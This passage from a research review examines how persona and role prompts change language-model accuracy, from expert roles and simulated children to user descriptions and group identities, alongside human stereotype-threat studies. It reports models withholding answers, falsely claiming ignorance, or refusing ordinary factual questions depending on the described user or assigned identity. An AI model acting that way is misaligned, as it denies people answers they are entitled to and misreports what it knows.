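| MMLU accuracy, % | Default setup | Empty system message | Average of 12 roles | Role matched to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
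| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | – | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling what it learned in pre-training. They point out that models more heavily tuned to follow system messages lose more. Among the three ordinary instruction-trained models, a matched role lowered Mistral's score by 1.4 points, Qwen's by 2.7 and Llama's by 22.1. That order fits their explanation, but three models can easily fall into the expected order by chance.

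Other figures in the table fit this explanation less well. Removing the default system message lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four models that have one. A default system message is also a kind of instruction, so removing it should have helped the models recall more. Perhaps any change from a model's usual setup lowers its accuracy.

The claim of expertise doesn't seem to be what lowers performance. The 12 roles include a storyteller, a critic and a "compliant assistant", and the difference between the matched role and the average of all 12 ranges from −2.8 to +2.1 points. Over the five models, the difference averages almost exactly zero.

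Length can't explain most of the loss either. Qwen's score fell by 3.6 points with the minimal role, which is about five tokens long, and by only another 1.7 with the next 145 tokens. The minimal role may even have shortened the prompt, since a new system message normally replaces Qwen's longer default one. Length could explain the further 1.7 points, but the researchers didn't test 150 tokens of neutral text, which they would have needed to find out.

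The roles themselves are also a problem, because Hu and colleagues used a "helpful assistant" instead of an expert for MMLU's social sciences and "other" subjects. Qwen's entire loss in the main results came from these two groups, where its scores fell by 4.6 and 5.7 points. Its scores with the STEM expert and the humanities scholar stayed at 68.3% and 63.6% in their own fields. This conflicts with the paper's statement that experts did worse in all four groups. Llama's scores did fall sharply with expert roles, from 58.9% to 45.1% in STEM and from 65.1% to 50.6% in the humanities.

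Llama's score in the social sciences was 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Loss of recall would push a model down towards 25%, but not below it. A model that favours one letter whatever the question could score below 25%, and the scoring method makes this a real possibility. A program compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, so the models didn't write answers. If a role makes a model more likely to begin its answer with a sentence, all four letters become unlikely, and the comparison between them may depend little on what the model knows. Hu and colleagues chose this method so that formatting wouldn't affect the results, but Hua and colleagues found that scoring by option probabilities can produce very large swings in scores, which nearly vanish when a judge reads the written answers.

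Interference with recall therefore remains a hypothesis. A simple test would be to have the same models write out their answers in the same roles.

### Writing, format and refusals

Hu and colleagues report that roles helped on other tasks. A language model graded replies to 80 two-part conversations on a scale of 1 to 10, and long roles raised scores in five of eight categories. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for STEM questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. In one example, a writing role turned a brief email into a more formal one with a subject line and a numbered list, and its grade rose from 7 to 9.

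The evidence on writing is limited, however. Each category has only ten conversations. In the main results, the matched role raised Qwen's writing score by 0.10, with a margin of error of about 0.5, and lowered the scores of Llama and Mistral.

The effect on refusals is more convincing. With a long "safety monitor" role, the model refused 56 of 79 jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around its safety training), or 70.9%, up from 42, or 53.2%. The long role also includes a direct instruction to keep "firm boundaries" against harmful content, but the minimal "You are a safety monitor.", which has no such instruction, still added about seven refusals. The roles had little effect on the two R1 models, which had lost their safety training and refused almost nothing in any role.

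### Roles combined with step-by-step reasoning

The largest claim in favour of expert roles comes from Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They tested 20 models on seven benchmarks and reported gains of up to 44 points. Their prompt tells the model that it is an expert in some role and should use that expertise to "think step-by-step before answering". They compared this prompt with the question alone and with the question plus "Let's think step by step."

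Gemma3-12B made the 44-point gain on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems with five options, where its score rose from 23.2% without a role to 67.3% with one. Guessing would score 20%, but the model is very unlikely to have been guessing, because it solved over 85% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems without a role. The low score more likely came from the marking program, which takes the first piece of text that looks like an answer. If a model discusses option A before choosing D, the program may record A. The same fault could explain losses such as Gemma3-12B's on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where it fell from 85.4% with the bare question to 51.4% with a role.

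Khan and colleagues also report only the best role prompt for each model and benchmark. For most models they tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions, giving six role prompts to compare with two baselines. If all eight prompts were equally good, one of the six role prompts would score highest 75% of the time. The best one beat the better baseline in about two thirds of cases.

Their smaller experiments are more informative. Without the step-by-step wording, an expert role raised all six models' scores on TriviaQA by 0.8 to 4.5 points. These gains may be overstated because the researchers chose the role and its position using the same questions. On OpenBookQA, the effect ranged from a loss of 13.8 points to a gain of 19.6.

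They also tested six models on three benchmarks with the word "expert" replaced by "top" or "amateur", or removed to leave a plain role. The prompt had been selected with "expert" in it, which gave that word an advantage, but comparing the other three versions with one another avoids this problem. "Top" beat the plain role in 8 of 18 cases and lost in 10, so the praise didn't help. "Amateur" did worse than the plain role in 17 of the 18. The cases aren't independent because they share models and questions, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation about imitated authors, in which a careful model has more to lose from a frame than to gain.

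Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, tested the effect of a role separately from that of a reasoning instruction. Eight models without built-in reasoning answered questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Their accuracy averaged 48.27% with a direct prompt, 52.68% when they were told to think step by step, and 52.52% when they were told to think step by step "as a reliability engineer". The reasoning instruction therefore accounted for the whole gain, and adding the role did not increase it. In four models with built-in reasoning, accuracy with the engineer prompt was within 0.51 points of accuracy with the direct prompt. However, several of the benchmarks cover medicine or competition mathematics, in which a reliability engineer is not an expert, so this is a weak test of roles that match the subject.

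### Advice and explanation

For open-ended questions, which have no answer key, the kind of question affects whether a role helps. For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,140 questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Advisory questions ask for guidance, for example about chest pain that gets worse on the stairs, while conceptual questions ask for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with the role of a general expert in the field, and with more detailed roles selected from a collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on six measures without being shown which prompt had produced them.

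| Average grade out of 5 | No role | General expert | Best-selected detailed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| All six measures, advisory questions | 4.376 | 4.387 | 4.403 |
| All six measures, conceptual questions | 4.435 | 4.330 | 4.319 |

The general expert role made answers sound more expert and less clear, but no more accurate. The detailed role scored slightly higher on advisory questions, by 0.027 points, but 0.116 lower on conceptual ones. Xiao and colleagues explain that caution and structure help someone asking for advice, while plain language helps someone trying to understand a mechanism. The role did best in medicine and psychology, and the prompt without a role did best in the other four fields.

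The detailed roles encourage professional terminology, so some of the change in depth and clarity comes from the model following the prompt. These roles also produced longer replies, and language models acting as judges tend to favour length. Because one model answered and another graded, the small advantage on advisory questions may not carry over to human readers.

### Where the results still conflict

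Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Salewski and colleagues found that an expert role can do better than a mismatched one, while Zheng and colleagues found that it did no better than no role. An expert role can also change how a reply reads, or how often a model refuses, while accuracy stays about the same. The gains that Luz de Araujo and colleagues report come mostly from roles that name a narrow topic.

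Zheng and colleagues found that none of 162 roles significantly changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU, but Hu and colleagues found that a role of about five tokens lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in what appears to be the same model on the same benchmark. Chance probably doesn't explain the conflict. Zheng and colleagues tested every role in four wordings on 2,410 questions, which gives a single score a standard error of about 0.9 points, so they should have seen a loss that size if most roles caused one. The difference in methods may explain it, since one group had the model give its answer directly, while the other supplied five worked examples and compared the probabilities of the answer letters. Running both methods on the same questions would show whether the role affects the model's knowledge or only the measurement.

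Nobody has compared "You are an expert in modular arithmetic" with "This problem involves modular arithmetic", so it is unclear whether the narrow roles help because of the claimed expertise or because they mention the topic. None of these studies tried an expert role on a model released in 2026. Preet and colleagues included GPT-5.4, but tested it only with a direct prompt.

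## Roles of low ability, given to the model or to the person asking

If a prompt tells a model to answer as a beginner in chemistry, a wrong answer can fit the role better than a right one, even if the model would have answered correctly in another role. The model answers worse "on purpose" only in the sense that its answer fits the role it was given.

### Flawed code in the prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, gave an early demonstration. For each of 30 problems from the HumanEval programming benchmark, the researchers wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They then tested Codex on 158 HumanEval tasks. The prompt for each task began with three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or no solutions.

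Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy solutions than when it contained correct ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. Telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

The bugs might simply have confused the model. The researchers think this unlikely, because Codex trained on GitHub code, which contains plenty of similar mistakes. The gap also grows with model size, which gives their view some support, since larger models usually cope better with odd input. But bad examples don't account for the whole gap. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so the correct examples must have helped.

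Codex was not trained to follow instructions, and its prompts contained three whole programs rather than a sentence such as "You are a novice". Its results therefore don't show how a modern assistant would respond to a low-ability role.

### Playing a small child

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) tested roles more directly in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the child's lines in conversations between a parent and a child aged one to six. Each conversation ended with a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that someone else can be mistaken. In one task, Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back, and the right answer is the cupboard. Three-year-olds often say the drawer, while most children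 get it right from about the age of four.

The researchers set up the role in three ways. One prompt gave the child's age. Another first had the model explain, as an expert, how children's understanding of other minds develops. The third contained about 100 lines of a real conversation with a child but did not give an age.

Overall, older simulated children gave more correct answers and longer replies. The researchers calculated accuracy only from replies that gave the right answer or the typical childish mistake, and counted "I don't know" separately. The younger ones' lower accuracy therefore came from wrong answers rather than abstention.

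The pattern had exceptions. GPT-4 answered the chocolate question correctly most of the time even when playing a one-year-old, and GPT-3.5 did not follow the expected order of ages with the expert prompt. The results for individual ages are also imprecise. Of the experiment's 1,296 conversations, the first two kinds of prompt had only 12 for each combination of model, task and age. If the true accuracy is 50%, a score from 12 conversations has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

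One printed reply shows that getting a question wrong in character can be difficult. Playing a two-year-old, the model correctly answered "Cupboard!" and added a note explaining that a child this young doesn't yet understand that others have different beliefs. The answer would have counted as a success even though the note describes a failure.

The false-belief tasks are famous, and Milička and colleagues think it plausible that the models' training text includes them. A model that answers "drawer" when playing a three-year-old may be drawing on accurate knowledge of how three-year-olds answer.

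### Roles that aren't weak enough

More recent studies mostly find the opposite problem, that models answer too well for the role. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) had 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 answer questions about short texts. Six models then answered the same questions, told to respond as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% right, while the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Newer models in the GPT and Gemini families did better than older or smaller ones.

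Balog and Bakken did not compare these scores with the models' scores without a role. Still, a model that scores 95.6% in the role could score at most 4.4 points higher without it. Translating the prompt into Norwegian made almost no difference in the two models they checked.

The researchers then told two models to play a below-average reader who gets only 65–70% of questions right. The instruction had little effect on Llama 3.3 70B, which still scored almost 28 points above the pupils. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite mostly followed it and scored about 7 points from the pupils' average, but it mostly got different questions wrong. The correlation between its success rates on individual questions and the pupils' was 0.34, compared with 0.90 between two separate groups of pupils.

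Limiting the information available to the models worked more reliably. When they could note only four facts from a text and had to answer without rereading it, all six scored within 3 to 13 points of the pupils' average.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, tested models in the roles of older children and on a wider range of abilities. Six models took ten browser-based tests inspired by a standard intelligence test for children. In one condition, the prompt gave only an age: 7, 10, 13 or 16. In the other, it also set detailed limits on vocabulary, reasoning and memory, based on recordings and writing by real children.

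| Total score, as a share of the maximum | Age 7 | Age 10 | Age 13 | Age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, age only | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4, detailed limits | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, age only | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed limits | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When the prompt gave only an age, GPT-5.4 scored as well at 7 as at 16. When the prompt gave detailed limits, scores rose modestly with age in the four stronger models but showed no clear pattern in the two open ones. Besides describing a child, some of these limits restricted what the model could carry from one page to the next. Even so, GPT-5.4 recalled strings of digits perfectly at every age. The total scores aren't perfectly comparable across ages, because the tests start at a different difficulty for each age.

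Other studies of simulated students report similar results. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), three models using seven existing methods scored within 14 points of the ceiling on SAT algebra questions, however weak the student they were meant to imitate. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) finds that models that struggle with mathematics are often better at imitating real students' results. *StudentSim* (2026) calls this a "competence paradox", in which a capable model's habits of reasoning and being helpful override the description of a weak learner.

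These findings are compatible with those of Milička and colleagues. Young children make one well-known mistake on false-belief tasks, and the training text probably links it to particular ages. A question about a new Norwegian text gives the model no such mistake to imitate, and the prompt contains the right answer. GPT-4's high accuracy when playing a one-year-old already suggested that it might be hard to lower stronger models' accuracy with such roles. In the earlier sum over types of author, "ten-year-old" may change the voice but leave most of the weight on authors who answer correctly.

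### Is the knowledge still there?

The reading experiment shows that a model can adopt a child's role without its scores falling, which is evidence against the idea that the role blocks access to the model's knowledge. When scores do fall, we can't tell from the scores whether the model lost access to the right answer or just gave a different one.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers that learn to separate true from false statements by a model's internal activity. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B the roles of historical people, such as Darwin, and tested it on false statements that each person would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether.

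Prompts changed the model's answers but left this internal signal largely intact. The probe scored false statements that the character would have believed as less false than similar ones the character would have rejected. But even in models trained on 300 in-character answers, the scores for the believed falsehoods rose by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 (typical false statement) to 1 (typical true one). When questioned about their claims, these trained models maintained them only 14% of the time.

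A role assigned only in a prompt therefore probably changes mainly what the model says. The evidence is indirect because Darwin was not a person of low ability. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than truth itself. A role could also make intact knowledge harder to use. If a model must solve a hard problem in a small child's words, it may not write down the intermediate steps it needs.

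### Describing the person who asks

A prompt can instead describe the user as someone of low ability. Such a user may need a simpler explanation, but the correct answer to a factual question stays the same.

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies before questions from TruthfulQA and a set of school science questions. All three models they tested were less accurate on TruthfulQA when the biography described someone with little education. Perez and others (2022) had found a similar effect but hadn't reported how the models did without a biography.

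Refusals explain only part of the loss in accuracy. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B refused no more often than usual, so their lower accuracy on TruthfulQA must have come mostly from wrong answers.

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions, using prompts that described the person asking. Some descriptions fitted the question, such as a trainee chronobiologist asking about a pioneer of the field. Others were picked at random from a large collection, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask the same question. The effect was most consistent on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

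| Accuracy on PubMedQA, % | No description | Description fits | Random description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 40.2 | 47.6* | 18.1* |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.0 | 48.2* | 36.0* |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1* |
| Llama 3.2 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 39.9* |
| Llama 4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 45.1* |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.1 | 47.8* | 41.8* |

*Significantly different from no description at the 5% level, in a paired test.*

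The reported 55% loss is Claude Sonnet 3's drop from 40.2% to 18.1%, or 22 percentage points. The other five models lost between 3 and 9 points. On GPQA, random descriptions had no significant effect on any model. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, only Claude Sonnet 3 lost significantly, falling from 87.6% to 60.0%.

All these prompts also included an instruction to act as an objective question-answering assistant. On SimpleQA, this instruction had already cut Claude Sonnet 3.5's relative change in accuracy from 22% to 0.3%, and Claude Sonnet 3's from 89% to 58%.

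### Wrong answers, refusals and simpler replies

Claude Sonnet 3 scored 18.1% on PubMedQA, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so it must often have declined to answer or kept choosing one option, such as "maybe".

To find out what went wrong, Akpinar and colleagues examined 2,000 cases from all the models and question sets in which a random description had changed whether the answer was correct. A language model labelled the replies using categories that it had worked out with one of the researchers:

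- In 868 cases, the model claimed not to know the answer.
- In 229, it withheld the answer because of what it inferred about the user's intentions.
- In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user.
- In 98, it refused on ethical grounds or turned to ethical issues in the user's field.

A reply can have more than one label, so replies of these kinds make up between 43% and 70% of the sample, depending on the overlap. The rest presumably include ordinary wrong answers and chance variation between runs. The sample also appears to include cases where the description turned a wrong answer into a right one, so withheld answers may account for an even larger share of the losses.

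Simplified replies were a smaller factor. Descriptions of people with a basic reading level led to simpler language, and the two Sonnet models sometimes gave wrong answers or steered the user towards easier material. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on GPQA fell from 54.7% to 48.5%, while Claude Haiku 3.5's accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the five sets.

Low status did not reliably reduce accuracy. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 57.6% on PubMedQA when the prompt described the user as someone with little authority on the subject, such as a high school student preparing a science project on it, compared with 53.2% without a description. The student's project matched the question, whereas the random descriptions usually had nothing to do with it. Most of the loss of accuracy in this study therefore seems to come from a mismatch between the person and the topic, rather than from a low expectation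 of the person.

The gains from matching descriptions may partly come from hints in the descriptions. One question asks where Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine, and one of its descriptions mentions chronobiology research "in German universities". The tested models wrote these descriptions after seeing the question. Without a control text, it is unclear how much such facts helped.

### Interpreting a low score

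*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (Milička, 2024) argues that testers can only measure a character that a model simulates. On this view, "the model cannot do this" means that nobody has yet found a character who can. This is a useful warning, but some failures are more informative than others. Failure after many strong prompts and some further training is real evidence that the model lacks the ability. A tester learns very little when a model fails while playing a five-year-old, because the tester asked for a five-year-old's answer.

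A high score in a weak role is much more informative than a low one. GPT-5.4 got 97.4% of the reading questions right while playing a fifth-grader, so its capability on those questions is at least that high. The Codex researchers reasoned similarly when they counted a model as capable of a task if prompting or a little further training could get it to do the task.

When a prompt describes the user, a low score measures the service that such a user receives but is weak evidence of the most the model can do. In one of Akpinar and colleagues' examples, a model correctly named Christopher Cockerell as the inventor of the hovercraft when the prompt did not describe the user. When the prompt described the user as a professional swimmer from Colombia, the model claimed to have no relevant knowledge.

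## Stereotype threat in people, and group identities given to models

A prompt such as "You are five years old" implies low ability, while "You are a woman" or "You are a religious person" does so only if the reader applies a stereotype. For three decades psychologists have studied whether such stereotypes lower people's test scores. According to the theory of stereotype threat, people who know of a negative stereotype about their group do worse on relevant tests because the risk of confirming it puts them under pressure, even if they don't believe it.

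### The original experiments

Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, gave 114 Black and White undergraduates at Stanford a half-hour test made up mostly of hard verbal questions from study guides for a graduate admissions exam. They told one group that the test would measure their verbal abilities and limitations. They told a second group that the test was for research into how people solve verbal problems. They told a third group the same thing as the second, but added that the test was also meant as a challenge.

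Black students did worse when the test was described as a measure of ability than they did under either of the other descriptions, and worse than White students who read the same description. The theory predicts that the description matters more for Black students than for White students, but the direct statistical test of this was not significant (p just under 0.19). The result was closer to significance when the researchers left out the challenge group (p just under 0.08).

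Steele and Aronson told all the students that the test was very difficult and that they shouldn't expect to get many questions right, to make their expectations as equal as possible. The experiment therefore tried to hold expectations constant, whereas an expectation frame changes them, and varied what a poor score would imply about the student.

A second experiment, with 20 Black and 20 White women, gave a clearer result. The figures are adjusted for the women's scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test.

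| Second experiment | Questions completed | Accuracy on those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Black students, "measures ability" | 12.4 | 39% |
| Black students, "problem solving" | 18.5 | 49% |
| White students, "measures ability" | 20.9 | 49% |
| White students, "problem solving" | 21.5 | 44% |

When the test was described as a measure of ability, Black students completed a third fewer questions than under the other description, and their accuracy was a fifth lower, so working slowly lowered their scores more than extra mistakes did. They spent an average of 94 seconds on each of the first five questions, compared with 71 under the other description. In the first experiment, they had completed the same number of questions under both descriptions, and their scores fell only because they were less accurate.

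The third experiment looked for the threat itself by having students who expected to take a test first fill in missing letters in words. Black students who expected a test of ability produced more words linked to race (3.7 on average, against 2.1), and only 25% of them stated their race on an optional question, compared with everyone in the other groups. In the fourth experiment, a question about race just before the test lowered Black students' scores, even though the researchers said they weren't measuring ability. That experiment had 11 people in each of its four groups.

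As Heckman (2023) points out, Black and White students scored the same without the threat only after adjustment for their earlier SAT results. Popular accounts often leave out this adjustment. Removing the threat removed the part of the gap that the SAT results didn't predict. In the first experiment, Black students had averaged 592 on the verbal SAT and White students 632.

Spencer, Steele and Quinn (1999) extended the theory to women with strong mathematical ability. *A Multiverse Meta-Analysis of Stereotype Threat for Women* (Schreier, 2025) describes their three experiments. In the first, women matched men on easy problems and did worse on hard ones, which could simply mean that hard problems are better at separating strong candidates from weaker ones. In the second, the researchers told some people that the test showed gender differences and others that it didn't. Women in the first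 group did worse than everyone else, while women in the second did as well as men. In the third, women did worse than men when the instructions didn't mention gender, but equally well when they ruled out a gender difference.

### Proposed causes

Steele and Aronson suggested several ways the threat might lower a score. Arousal could narrow what a person notices, worry could take up attention, and people could become self-conscious or too cautious. They might also come to expect failure and stop trying. Later researchers concentrated on working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018), in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, summarize the argument that suppressing unwelcome thoughts takes up some of this store and leaves less for difficult problems. On an easy test, a threatened person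 may do better than usual because they are trying harder.

The direct evidence for these causes is mixed. Some studies of women under stereotype threat recorded higher blood pressure and skin conductance. But Steele and Aronson found no difference in reported anxiety, effort or distracting thoughts in their second experiment, and suspected that their questionnaires were insensitive or came too late. Spencer and colleagues tested three possible causes, and only anxiety came near significance (p = 0.09).

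### What larger studies found

Psychologists usually report these effects as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a *d* of −0.5 is a loss of 10 points. Several early meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, estimated the average loss for women in mathematics at between 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations.

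Critics doubted those averages. Stoet and Geary (2012) found that only 55% of the articles that could have replicated Spencer and colleagues' result did so, and half of those had adjusted for earlier mathematics scores. Of the experiments without this adjustment, only 30% replicated the result. The adjustment is risky because, if the theory is right, stereotype threat may have lowered the women's earlier scores too.

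Flore and colleagues fixed their methods and analysis in advance, then tested 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14. Much of the design favoured finding an effect. The pupils were high achievers, boys and girls sat the test together, and the researchers compared an explicit statement of the stereotype with an explicit denial of it. They found no overall effect among the girls, and no effect that depended on how much a girl identified with mathematics or with her gender, how anxious mathematics made her, or how hard the test was.

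In the newest replication, *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues repeated a 2005 experiment by Johns, Schmader and Martens eight times across several laboratories, with 1,502 people in all. The original had found a *d* of −0.82 among 45 women. Among the 822 women in the replications, it was −0.006, with a plausible range from −0.15 to 0.14, which doesn't overlap with the original range of −1.45 to −0.18. On the test with a standard deviation of 20 points, the effect falls from 16 points to about a tenth of a point.

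A review by Shewach and colleagues (2019) concluded that the effects of stereotype threat on high-stakes tests "range from negligible to small" (quoted in Dolan, 2019, *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*). Schreier's master's thesis combines 92 studies with 11,608 women and finds an average *d* of −0.18 on science and mathematics tests. Schreier considers even this trivial, because there are signs that studies that found an effect were more likely to be published. Losses were larger in small studies than in precise ones, and larger in early studies than in recent ones. However, one statistical model built to detect selective reporting showed no evidence of it.

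In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy, who has studied stereotype threat for over 20 years, defends the theory. Murphy argues that critics confuse the experience of threat with one of its possible results, lower scores. In Murphy's view, scores fall only when worry about the stereotype is active, the stakes are high and the test is near the limit of the person's ability. Murphy also suggests that stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened, and that methods from the 1990s no longer work as a result.

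A decline over time fits that explanation, but it would also appear if small early studies had exaggerated the effect. Flore and colleagues found no influence of test difficulty, and in Schreier's analysis neither difficulty nor identification with the subject explained much of the variation between results, although both were expected to matter.

There is less evidence about race. At a historically Black university, Alston, Darity and colleagues followed the procedure of earlier experiments and found no effect, whether the experimenter was a Black woman or a White man. Students there may already face less of the threat. Murphy cites a meta-analysis, accepted for publication, in which the effect on Black people's scores persists while the effect on women's mathematics scores fades. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* describes a planned study of about 2,700 Black students at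 27 American sites, which should provide much better evidence.

The average effect of stereotype threat on women's mathematics scores looks close to zero, and a loss of more than about 0.15 standard deviations is unlikely under the usual laboratory procedure. The size of the effect on Black students is still uncertain. Some AI papers describe stereotype threat with more confidence. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), for example, still calls it well documented and illustrates it with women's mathematics scores. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, count it among the harms that a model's text can do to human readers, which is a separate question from whether models show it.

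### Teacher expectancy

Another well-known theory holds that other people's expectations affect a person's performance. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968) told primary school teachers that a test had identified pupils about to make rapid progress, but they had picked the names at random. By the end of the year, these pupils had gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates, mainly in the youngest classes. The proposed explanation is that teachers treated the named pupils differently, for example by giving them more attention. In their 2005 review, Jussim and Harber concluded that such effects exist but are usually small, and that teachers' expectations predict results largely because they are accurate.

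A pupil can benefit from a teacher's high expectations without knowing about them, whereas stereotype threat requires the test-taker to be aware of the stereotype. Because the model reads its prompt, a sentence in the prompt is a poor counterpart to teacher expectancy. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues is a better one, because a description of the model changed how people worked with it although the model never saw the description. A tester who allows a model fewer attempts because they expect little of it would have a similar influence.

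### Group identities and reasoning

The best-known evidence of a similar pattern in models comes from *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models 19 identities defined by race, gender, religion, disability or politics, such as "an Asian person", "a woman", "a physically-disabled person" and "a Barack Obama supporter". The models then answered questions from 24 datasets covering mathematics, science, law, history, ethics and programming.

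Most of the results are for the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers assigned each identity with three different instructions and ran each instruction three times. Their baseline was the role of "a human", which did about as well as no role.

The losses below are relative, so a fall from 60% to 40% counts as a 33% drop. The physically disabled and religious roles lost more than 35% overall compared with "a human". The religious role lost 69% on college chemistry but had no significant loss on high school world history. The physically disabled role did significantly worse than the able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 datasets. The same model's answer was no when the researchers asked it directly whether disability affects mathematical ability.

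Roles from the two groups at the centre of the human research lowered scores much less. "A woman" had the highest overall score of the 19 roles, and "an African person" did significantly worse than "a human" on only four datasets. Llama 2's scores, by contrast, differed significantly by gender and by race on at least half the datasets.

GPT-4 Turbo showed the least bias, but 42% of its roles still had a significant drop on at least one dataset. With 24 independent comparisons per role, about 45% of roles with no true loss would show at least one such drop by chance. The 42% is therefore weak evidence of bias on its own, though Gupta and colleagues mention a 15% gap between the Trump supporter and Obama supporter roles on some datasets.

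### Stated refusals

Many of ChatGPT-3.5's errors were refusals that cited the identity. In the religious role, it declined to answer a physics question, responding that its beliefs centred on faith and that it lacked the expertise. In the physically disabled role, it responded that it couldn't do legal research. Such refusals made up 58% of the errors in the physically disabled role, 49% in the religious role, 35% in the atheist role and less than 11% in the roles defined by race, gender or politics.

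A rough calculation suggests that refusals alone could account for nearly all of the average loss in the physically disabled role, unless the model mainly refused questions that it would have got wrong. If the able-bodied role gets 60% of questions right, the average relative drop of 33% that Gupta and colleagues report for this pair leaves the physically disabled role with 40%. About 35 of the 60 questions it misses in every 100 are refusals, so it gets 40 right out of 65 attempts. That is an accuracy of about 62%, slightly above the able-bodied score. If the able-bodied score is 50% or 70% instead, the physically disabled role's accuracy among attempts is 55% or 68%.

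Gupta and colleagues checked this by comparing pairs of roles only on questions the model answered in both. The losses shrank for the pairs with many refusals, but large differences remained on some datasets. For example, the model's accuracy on college mathematics was 39% lower in the role of a Trump supporter than in the role of an Obama supporter. The check used a single run of one instruction and covered five pairs on 24 datasets, so a few of the 120 differences would be large by chance. The role probably causes some extra wrong answers, but how many is uncertain.

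The instructions also asked for something close to this behaviour. One said that the model's responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". The other two required the model to answer strictly in accordance with the identity or its characteristics. A model that associates religious people with ignorance of chemistry could follow such an instruction by getting chemistry questions wrong. That association is a bias, and Gupta and colleagues are right to object to it, but instructing a model to match someone's abilities is different from merely mentioning a group.

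### 162 roles with a control

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used a plainer instruction, "You are a" followed by the role. They tested 162 roles on seven models, including many group identities as well as occupations, political figures and levels of education. Their controls were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, which show how much scores vary when only the wording changes. On every model and dataset, scores varied more across the 162 roles than across the controls.

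The largest gap was 38.6 points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, between "asexual person", which scored highest, and "person with fascism ideology", which scored lowest. If all 162 roles were equally good and the results for any two differed on 5% to 20% of the questions, chance would produce a gap of only about three to six points.

Averaged over three datasets, the gap was 20.8 points for GPT-3.5 and 4.6 for GPT-4, the smallest of any model. On a test of social bias where only half the questions had a definite answer, the share of "unknown" answers differed between roles by 46 points for GPT-3.5 and 9 for GPT-4. These models date from 2023 and early 2024. Because two models from the same period differed this much, the figures for GPT-3.5 are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

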